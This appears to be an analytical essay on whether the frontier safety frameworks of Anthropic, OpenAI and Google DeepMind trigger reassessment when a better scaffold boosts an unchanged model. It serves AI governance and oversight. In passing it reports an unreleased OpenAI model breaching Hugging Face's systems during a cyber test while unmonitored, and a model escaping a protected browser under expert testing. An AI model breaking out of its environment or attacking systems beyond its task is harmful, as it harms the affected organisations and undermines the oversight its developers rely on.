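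Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anthropic wanted its Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, and it found this hard to combine with last-minute changes in its activities. The cost is a longer possible delay. Suppose a report describes the company as of January 15 and appears on February 14. The next one is due by August 14, so a scaffold that Anthropic finishes on January 16 could wait almost seven months for a public analysis. That is close to the old rule's six months plus about a month for testing. At the 3x a year that Anthropic informally estimated for post-training gains in 2024, seven months would bring

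3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9x.

Version 3.4 is the latest known version of the policy. It was still current around September 1, when Anthropic issued the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### An old model with a much better scaffold

Suppose Anthropic is the developer whose April control loop doubled a model's success on hacking exercises. Customers already use the model, and Anthropic analyzed the model's risks in a January report.

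The public trigger appears not to apply, because Anthropic has not released a new model. If it sells the loop as a new agent product, one could call this a new public deployment of the old model. Even then, the old model with its new loop would have to be significantly more capable than every model Anthropic has analyzed, including the old model itself and any stronger model analyzed since.

The internal trigger raises the same difficulty, since it also compares one model with another. A careful company might follow the spirit of the rule and compare the old model's risks in April with its January analysis, but the wording does not require this. The policy still has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so better hacking ability counts under the internal trigger only if it makes sabotage or automated research more dangerous.

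The scaffold has the clearest effect on a model that Anthropic has never released. Staff might use such a model only for short, supervised coding jobs, and Anthropic might leave it out of the January report because it seems no more dangerous than the public models. If the April loop then lets thousands of copies carry out research projects unsupervised, the model falls within the scope of the next report even though its weights haven't changed. The boundary is vague because Anthropic does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", and a setup where a researcher checks the results each morning might not qualify. The clause adds nothing for a model already on sale, because Risk Reports cover it anyway.

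So the old model with the new loop most likely won't be covered until the next scheduled report. Under version 3.4, that report must address the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions", a phrase broad enough to include a new loop. Anthropic also promises either to keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report notable departures from them. If the January report relied on a person approving the model's commands, and the April loop removes that step, Anthropic has to report the change even if it thinks the model is no more capable.

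Triggers based on new models are arguably usually enough for scaffolds that already exist when the newest model is tested. An older model rarely outperforms the newest one in the same scaffold, so if Anthropic tests its newest model with the best scaffold available and finds the risk acceptable, the older one is probably acceptable too. But a scaffold that appears a month later may improve every model Anthropic has, including the newest, and neither trigger clearly covers that.

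### Risk Reports and system cards in practice

In 2026 Anthropic released models so often that it published analyses more frequently than the schedule required. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how the model changes the latest Risk Report's analysis, as the February trigger required. Anthropic also tested this model far more thoroughly than it had tested Claude Opus 4.1 the year before, with expert probing and two trials of how much the model helped people with biological tasks.

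Anthropic wrote a separate risk report for Mythos Preview. The report analyzed the threat of a model that has "powerful affordances" (access and tools that let it act) within an organization and uses them to manipulate the organization's systems or decisions. Under this definition, the risk depends on both what the model learned in training and what Anthropic connects it to, so a new scaffold could change the risk.

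The first regular report, Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, drew its arguments about sabotage partly from experience with earlier models, training incentives and tests of the model's behavior before deployment. These arguments concern what a model is inclined to do, whereas a better scaffold mainly changes what it is able to do. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim depends more on ability, so a capability gain from a better scaffold could weaken it.

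The August misalignment section concentrates on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It covers all the others in about one page, where any gain in an older model would have to appear. Anthropic listed four limitations of its analysis there. One is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, but none is specifically about better tools or scaffolds. Covering the older models so briefly may be sensible if the two strongest models account for most of the risk, but it is much less than retesting each old model with the latest software.

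The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 and came out by August 14, about ten days before the six-month deadline. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The lag matters because a report can omit newer models. According to a LessWrong post on the report's misalignment model (2026), the report did not have to include Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic released it after the coverage date.

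Gains have also become harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. If a model already solves nearly everything in a test with a simple scaffold, a better scaffold can hardly raise its score. Anthropic could therefore rerun its old tests with the April loop, find almost no change and conclude that the loop made no difference.

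The scheduled reports identified some problems unrelated to new weights. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's August disclosure that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So a regular review can catch changes that a trigger based on new models would miss, if its writers look for them.

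### How much depends on Anthropic's judgment

The threshold for automated research shows how long such a judgment can remain open. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 offers two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company observes or expects progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a baseline of 9x a year would have to become

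9² = 81x.

The second condition automatically counts gains from scaffolding, because it measures how fast AI capabilities advance with whatever software the models run in. But it is much too coarse to trigger a re-evaluation for a single scaffold, and it is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR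 agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that particular model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast. But nearly four months had passed since the date the August report described, and the rules set no time limit for resolving the question. A company unsure whether a new scaffold makes a model significantly more dangerous could take just as long, and the 30-day period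 would not start until it decided.

Outside review offers a partial check. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

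Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. A reviewer can easily check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, but would have no agreed measure for judging Anthropic's decision that a better scaffold was not significant enough to need an update.

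## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: new agents and changed deployments

OpenAI started with a tighter compute trigger than Anthropic's and later dropped it. It published the original rule in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI said it would run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough.

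Version 2, from April 2025, contains neither condition. OpenAI now asks whether a planned release could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that its existing safeguards don't address. The release can be a new model, an agent or a new feature, so some scaffolds count.

### The 2023 beta

Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is two doublings, so OpenAI's rule called for tests about twice as often under steady growth. At the growth rates Anthropic later assumed for training compute and better algorithms, about 11.8x a year combined, effective compute doubles in

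12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 11.8 ≈ 3.4 months

and quadruples in about 6.7 months. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI did not define effective compute or explain how it would measure it.

Neither condition clearly covers a better control loop, which leaves effective compute unchanged and is hardly a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Read literally, the wider promise to catch any non-trivial change, including after training, would cover scaffolds. But OpenAI set no numerical threshold for such a change, so the promise worked only if someone measured how much each scaffold improved capability.

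The beta also required OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to send a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee that makes recommendations on safeguards. This fell short of a commitment to test every month, though one of the beta's two example scenarios describes monthly evaluations.

In that scenario, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique. Its updated forecasts show that a model still in training will probably reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, and OpenAI halts the model's development until protections are in place. So a better prompting technique could stop a training run even though no weights had changed. OpenAI did not describe what it would do about models already on sale, which the same technique would presumably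 improve too.

### What replaced the compute trigger

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a plausible reason for moving away from compute as a trigger. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, because these advances can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. If a little training can bring a large gain, a doubling of compute may come too late to be a useful signal. However, OpenAI did not make this argument about the old compute trigger, and its list of twelve key changes does not mention removing it.

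The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised clearer operational guidance on how the company evaluates its models. The guidance on when to test consists mainly of one general rule and four examples. Under the general rule, the framework applies to any new or updated deployment if both of these are true:

- It has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold.
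- An existing Safeguards Report does not address the risks that go with that threshold.

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High level, at which a model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical level, at which it also needs them during development. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.

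This rule works better than a compute multiple when a model is just below the High threshold. Such a model needs only a small improvement to cross it, so even a modest new scaffold may have a plausible chance of taking it there. It may be safe to leave the same scaffold untested on a much weaker model, but a rule based on doublings treats the two models alike.

The second condition also creates a gap for models that have already reached a capability threshold. Suppose a model is at High in cybersecurity and has a matching Safeguards Report. A control loop that doubles its success on hacking exercises may still leave it short of Critical, so the general rule would not require a new assessment even though the model has become much more useful to an attacker. That situation has become common. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to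 its *Path to Astra* (2026).

When the framework applies, OpenAI runs automated tests before deployment, each with a score set in advance that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or probing by outside experts. Under Anthropic's six-month rule, customers could use a new agent for months before the first test. Testing before deployment prevents this, but only for agents that OpenAI recognizes as covered.

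Version 2 is the latest known version, but OpenAI intends to change it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company needs an approach broader than the current framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied version 2's definition of Critical in *Path to Astra*.

### The four examples

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

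- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the change means that the model's Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (a distilled model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger one)

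Unlike the first example, the second can cover an old model with new software. An agentic system is a model together with its scaffold, so the weights don't need to change. If OpenAI launched the April control loop as an agent, it would count if the model and loop together could do substantially more than earlier systems. Anthropic's current triggers for an analysis between Risk Reports are narrower, because they compare one model with another. An old model whose new loop only brings it level with the newest system would probably not count, because it would not advance the frontier.

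For the third example, OpenAI mentions allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. Giving a chat model a terminal and a control loop could easily qualify as a new feature. Whether it calls for a new assessment depends on how the testers ran the model in January. If they tested only single answers, their report describes something much weaker than the April product and no longer applies. If they used a control loop about as good as April's, the report may still be accurate. This is a sensible rule, and it gives the company a reason to test thoroughly the first time.

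Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" in the fourth example would exclude intended gains, such as when an engineer builds a loop to double a model's success rate. OpenAI presumably did not mean to exempt gains it had predicted, and the general rule can cover them anyway. A more practical problem is that no one can identify an unexpected gain without measuring it, and version 2 contains no schedule for checking small updates.

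Gradual improvement is therefore a matter of judgment. If ten successive software updates each raise a model's success rate by 5%, the total increase is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

or 63%, although no single update looks significant. The third example offers some protection, because it compares the deployment with the existing report and not with the previous update. Sooner or later the report stops describing the product. But nobody has a fixed date on which to check whether this has happened.

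According to a footnote to the fourth example, models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision) from a model below the High threshold will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper copy, which is usually weaker than the original. It is less reassuring for fine-tuning, which developers often use to make a model better at something. Because the footnote applies only when the original model is below High, it will cover fewer models over time as more of them reach that threshold.

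The SAG decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the company's board can reverse leadership's decision. This process lets OpenAI settle borderline cases quickly, but only if someone notices that a case is borderline and raises it. That is most likely for a major launch and least likely for a routine update to an agent's tools.

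### Testing with the best scaffold available

OpenAI protects against later scaffolding gains mainly by how it tests. Under version 2, it tries to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of a system. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Anthropic's 2024 rules set a lower minimum and did not require a strong scaffold.

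The phrase "presently-available" limits the promise to scaffolds that exist at the time of the test. Because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time test of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. It says it includes this uncertainty in its assessments, watches for new elicitation techniques, and will "reassess our evaluations as needed".

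If a test gives only a lower bound, the SAG must add an allowance for later scaffolds, g(T) in the safety-margin inequality, before it can conclude that a model will stay below a threshold. OpenAI accepts that g(T) is greater than zero but doesn't estimate it or say how far below a threshold a result must be. Version 2 also sets no date for the next test, so T isn't fixed. Anthropic's 2024 rules at least had the six-month limit and required an informal forecast of gains before the next round.

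The promise to "reassess our evaluations" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI will retest released models when a better technique appears, or only that it will improve its methods before testing the next model. The second reading fits the words slightly better, because an evaluation is a test, not a verdict on a particular model. On that reading, the April loop would lead OpenAI to improve its tests for a model due in June but not to retest the January model.

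The difference matters most for scaffolds that outsiders write. A customer who builds a strong control loop on OpenAI's API hasn't changed anything that OpenAI deploys, so the four examples don't cover that case. The third example requires a change in deployment conditions, and OpenAI would not have made one, even if a widely used public scaffold arguably made the old Capabilities Report inapplicable. Only the commitment to watch for new techniques applies, and OpenAI's staff decide what to do after noticing one.

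### Fine-tuned versions

The beta contained a stricter promise about elicitation. OpenAI said it would measure the "worst known case" by testing versions of each model that had no safety measures and were fine-tuned for the kind of misuse in question. For biological weapons, this would have meant training a copy of the model to be as helpful as possible to someone making such a weapon.

Under version 2, OpenAI still removes refusals, which may require a separate version of the model. Removing refusals does not train the model to excel at a dangerous task, however. Further fine-tuning now depends on the access OpenAI expects attackers to have. OpenAI's only example is a model whose weights it plans to release.

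Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected in April 2025 that the company had cut back this commitment without listing it among the changes. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and he preferred that OpenAI withdraw a promise rather than keep it on paper and ignore it. His main complaint was that OpenAI should have been open about the change. He was right about that, because OpenAI says in the change log that it will consider a range of elicitation techniques, and a reader who hadn't seen the beta would not learn that the company had dropped one.

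One argument for the change, based on the new rule, is that someone who can reach a model only through ChatGPT cannot retrain it however they like, so a test on a specially trained copy overstates what that person can do. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes its weights, the third example calls for a new assessment at that point. Custom training for every area of risk also takes time, and OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

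This defense is weaker if the weights are stolen, because a thief can fine-tune them regardless of what access OpenAI intended to offer. The framework requires stronger security for models at the High level, but OpenAI uses its tests to decide which models are at that level. A model that reaches High only after fine-tuning could score below High on the ordinary tests, receive weaker security and be easier to steal.

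The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's more sensible structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the protections work, so the reviewer concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same criticism could apply to the timing rules, which don't define "plausible", "substantial" or "significant".

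### Thresholds for a model with tools

Some of OpenAI's thresholds describe a model together with its tools. In version 2, one of the two ways to reach Critical in cybersecurity is for "a tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. One way to reach Critical in biology is for a model connected to tools and laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat. The High threshold for self-improvement requires a model to have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could hardly do that without a scaffold that lets it edit and run code.

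These thresholds don't apply to the model alone, so a better scaffold can take an existing model across one of them without any change to the model itself. OpenAI's tests partly reflect this. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests both a system's knowledge and its ability to use relevant tools, for example to order ingredients online.

However, the scope rule applies only where thresholds exist, and version 2 has none for some of the abilities that scaffolds improve most. The beta had a category for model autonomy, and a model could reach its Medium level by completing well-specified coding tasks "with basic scaffolding". In version 2, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a category with thresholds and moved the rest of model autonomy to "Research Categories", which it studies but has not given thresholds. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions,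 such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The framework therefore covers a scaffold that helps a model work alone for days only if the scaffold also gives the model a plausible chance of crossing a threshold for weapons, hacking or self-improvement.

OpenAI defended the move by arguing that the threat models for autonomy were not yet mature enough. It also dropped persuasion from the framework, preferring to handle it through usage policies and investigations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the reasoning for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". With persuasion removed, no improvement in a model's ability to manipulate people, whether from new weights or a new scaffold, can trigger an assessment under version 2.

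### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one. The new framework applies to models that fall under those laws, and it covers what happens after release in more detail than the Preparedness Framework does.

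OpenAI repeats the lower-bound rule there in almost the same words, and again gives progress in scaffolding as a reason for it. It adds that it will apply "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It gives no figure for these margins, but says it has treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out, as with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

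OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks must now include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the January model, OpenAI might write that the risk is acceptable as long as no available scaffold lets the model solve more than half of a set of hacking exercises. If the April loop took the model past half, it would break a condition set in advance, leaving less room to argue about whether the gain was significant. This may be the most useful idea in either document for dealing with scaffolds, because OpenAI can tailor the trigger for reassessment to the weak point of each assessment. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the conditions, and it doesn't have to include one about scaffolding.

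For models subject to the EU rules, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting them has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and changes in the model's use or its "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. Connecting an old model to a powerful new agent loop could be such an integration. A customer's scaffold might count as a change in use, but the wording is less clear about that case.

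The framework also reintroduces a scheduled review, in which OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU rules, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids work on a model that will soon no longer be the company's most capable. However, customers may keep using the older model for much longer, with scaffolds that have appeared since its last assessment.

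Between these checks, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. Such tests could be used to find out, with little effort, what the April loop adds, but the wording doesn't require OpenAI to run them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the agents built on it

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI applied the framework to it before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI reported that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

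By September 1 OpenAI had settled the question. It reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 newer ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while working on this set. Experts also had Astra break out of a protected browser and take full control of a well-defended operating system.

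OpenAI described the result as what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". The published results for the new set came from a configuration that gives defenders wider cyber access than ordinary users get. Version 2 of the framework requires this, since testers are supposed to measure the strongest available system rather than the typical product.

The agents that came later are a better test of how OpenAI treats a change of scaffold. On September 29, nearly four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, instead of giving them their own card. It described them in the change log as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". A week earlier, it had also used the Astra card to cover two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

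The description suggests that OpenAI saw dots as a new product covered by Astra's existing assessment, rather than as an agent that substantially advanced the frontier. That may well be right, because OpenAI had already tested Astra as an agent with tools, and in cybersecurity dots had no higher threshold left to cross. But an agent that runs all the time can make more attempts at a task and work on it for longer, which could make an earlier test less informative.

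OpenAI changed another scaffold on the day it launched Astra. According to the launch page, it updated the harness for Codex, its coding agent, to make the model faster at operating a computer. The update and Astra's own efficiency together made tasks 1.9 times faster, but OpenAI did not give separate figures for the two. The framework applied anyway because Astra was a new frontier model. If OpenAI had released the harness a month later, it would have had to decide whether a faster agent was a significant new feature.

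An incident that summer gives some reason to doubt such decisions. During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That decision was about monitoring rather than which deployments to assess, but the scope rule depends on the same sort of forecast. OpenAI's staff have to judge whether a system has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold before they give it the full set of tests.

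## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: from fixed multiples to material gains

Google DeepMind, the Google lab that makes the Gemini models, also began with numerical triggers and later replaced them with a judgment about capability. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" (Google DeepMind, 2024). Since September 2025 it has asked whether a new version of a model is materially more capable than before. Gains from any source, including a scaffold, could count, but the company looks for them mainly after further training.

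### The 2024 schedule

The framework centers on capability thresholds that Google DeepMind calls critical capability levels (CCLs). One of the first was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organizations. Testers would run "early warning evaluations", and passing meant that a model might reach a CCL before the next round of tests. If a model passed before the matching safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or add precautions such as more precise tests.

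The sixfold interval was longer than Anthropic's fourfold one. At the growth rates Anthropic later assumed for training compute and algorithms, about 11.8x a year combined, effective compute grows sixfold in

12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 11.8 ≈ 8.7 months,

so the three-month condition would usually have come first. Whether that condition covered scaffolds is unclear. Anthropic's three-month rule mentioned tooling, but Google DeepMind's mentioned only fine-tuning, and a new control loop isn't fine-tuning. If "3 months of fine-tuning progress" simply meant three months on the calendar, testers would have been back soon anyway and could have included the loop. If it meant a certain amount of improvement from fine-tuning, the loop would have added nothing toward the next test.

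Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds but gave no size for it. Anthropic's informal figure of 3x a year for post-training gains gives a rough idea of what would have been adequate. In the worst case, a model gains almost 6x in effective compute and three months of post-training improvements before its next test, which comes to

6 × 3^(1/4) ≈ 7.9x.

The buffer therefore had to be about 8x, before allowing for test errors. The same calculation for Anthropic's first policy gives 5.3x.

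Google DeepMind only aimed to meet this schedule, and it did not plan to have the framework in place until early 2025. By that February, it had used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 2.0, published the same month, still called for tests of how close a model was to a CCL, but by version 3.0, published in September, both numbers had been removed.

### The materiality test in version 3.0

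Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version of the same model needs another if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind reasons that a material change may alter the model's risks or undermine the company's grounds for accepting them.

To find such changes, Google DeepMind runs a broad set of capability tests in areas such as coding and reasoning. It may run them after pretraining or post-training, for example. If the results suggest a material gain, the company carries out the risk assessment, though it can skip any step where its earlier work still holds.

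This duty lasts until Google DeepMind retires the model or deploys a more capable one. The cutoff saves work, and an attacker would usually prefer the newer model. But if the newer model also has stronger safeguards, the older one with a good scaffold could be easier to misuse.

### What version 3.1 changed

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. This version calls the full set of tests a "critical capability assessment". Its rule for when to repeat the assessment is narrower than before in one way and broader in another.

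| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for another assessment | 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | The same kind of gain, if it could also undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| End of the duty | None stated | Retirement of the model, or deployment of a more capable one | None stated |
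| Scaffolds in the tests | Plans for state-of-the-art elicitation | "Appropriate scaffolding" | Appropriate scaffolding and computing at the time of use, chosen for each threat |

The rule is narrower because a material gain alone no longer requires new testing. Google DeepMind must also believe that the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable. The company therefore does not have to rerun every test on a model that has improved but remains far from any threshold. It also makes two judgments before it has to test, whereas version 3.0 required one.

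Both judgments start from a "material capability change assessment", which staff typically do on new checkpoints (saved states of a model's weights) after a post-training run. They consider where the checkpoint came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may then run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm the model is still below the thresholds.

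The baseline is the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, even if Google DeepMind has released other versions since. Small gains since that checkpoint therefore accumulate, and ten successive gains of 5% count as a gain of 63%.

The glossary weakens the rule somewhat, because its example of a material increase is a new version that reaches a CCL the previous version had not. Version 3.1 has only one CCL for cyberattacks, so a model already past it has no higher level to reach, even if its hacking ability doubles. The main text handles this case better, because Google DeepMind's justification for deploying such a model depends on its safeguards, which a large gain could make inadequate. OpenAI's general rule has no such provision for a model between its High and Critical levels.

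Version 3.1 also omits the clause that ended the duty when a stronger model came out. Read literally, the framework now requires Google DeepMind to check every new version of an old model. This change will matter little if the company seldom updates models it has already replaced, and it applies to new scaffolds only if an unchanged model with new software counts as a new version.

The framework also adds "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. Google DeepMind set one for weapons and one for a model's ability to evade basic oversight. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

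Version 3.1 is the latest known version. Google DeepMind was still assessing models against both kinds of level in October 2026. It promises to review the framework at least once a year.

### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind doesn't wait for a model to reach a CCL before it acts. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each one, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Let A be the alert threshold, θ the CCL, e the allowance for test error, and m the most the model could gain before its next assessment. A model that scores below A stays below the CCL as long as

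A + m + e ≤ θ.

Under the 2024 schedule, m had a limit that the company could at least try to estimate, such as the 7.9x above. Under a materiality test, m is the largest gain that Google DeepMind would consider immaterial, plus any gain its checks overlook. Those checks are likely to overlook the gain from a scaffold that arrives without a new checkpoint, and the rule doesn't limit how large that gain can be.

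Google DeepMind may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. It may also update a threshold when a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model's risks are acceptable and that the model is still distant from the CCL. This could move the threshold closer to the CCL, which is reasonable if the original was too cautious, but it also lets the company shrink the buffer just as a model enters it.

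The thresholds have also become less mechanical. In 2024 a model triggered the warning by passing a set of tests. In version 3.1 an alert threshold may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. Experts could account for a new scaffold that the standard tests leave out, but people outside the company would find it harder to check whether a model has reached such a threshold.

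### An agent product built on an unchanged model

Suppose Google assesses a model in January, and in April its engineers write a control loop that doubles the model's success on hacking exercises. Google then sells the model and loop together as a coding agent.

The glossary in version 3.1 treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from "the same foundational training run". The agent therefore contains no new frontier model, and the rule for first deployments doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the agent is a new version of the old model. The glossary never defines a version separately from a checkpoint, though the word could be stretched to cover a model with new tools. The routine check would probably never begin, because the procedure compares checkpoints, usually after a post-training run, and the loop involves no new checkpoint or post-training. If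 staff ran the check anyway, general benchmarks in January's setup would show no change.

Google DeepMind defines its capability levels for "models or systems", but its rule for repeating the assessment is about versions of the model. When explaining the security it recommends for models that speed up AI research, the company says it expects the acceleration to come from models integrated into workflows "rather than the model alone". A scaffold can therefore take an old model across one of these levels.

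The framework's section on testing does mention scaffolding. Google DeepMind's testers try to use appropriate scaffolding, computing and other aids so that they also assess the systems "that will likely be produced with the model". This looks further ahead than OpenAI's promise to use the best scaffolds presently available. If the January testers expected a coding agent and built a good one for their tests, their result may already cover the April product. But testers have to guess which products will follow, and Google DeepMind promises only to "seek to" test this way.

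Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind deploys it externally only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Selling the April agent might count as a new external deployment and require a new decision. The company applies a similar rule to "high-risk internal deployments", which include automating AI research, once a model has reached a threshold in that area. Engineers who use an old model to automate AI research might therefore need approval even though its weights haven't changed. These reviews offer the least protection when a model was just below every threshold in January, because Google DeepMind already considers its risk acceptable under the framework.

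Monitoring after release could catch some of what the version rule misses. Google might notice accounts using the agent to break into systems, or trace an unusually capable attack to a loop that a customer wrote. This is useful because customer-built loops are the hardest case for any rule based on the developer's own releases. But monitoring is better at finding misuse than at measuring ability, and it works only after people start using the new scaffold. Google DeepMind says it strives to learn from monitoring and may update its risk assessments as a result. It does not specify a finding that would require it to repeat the full tests.

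### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind has fully assessed its largest models, including one that was an update to an earlier model. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025. Three months later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which builds on Gemini 3 Pro. The model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the company again carried out a full evaluation, but it summarizes the results in a single table and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail.

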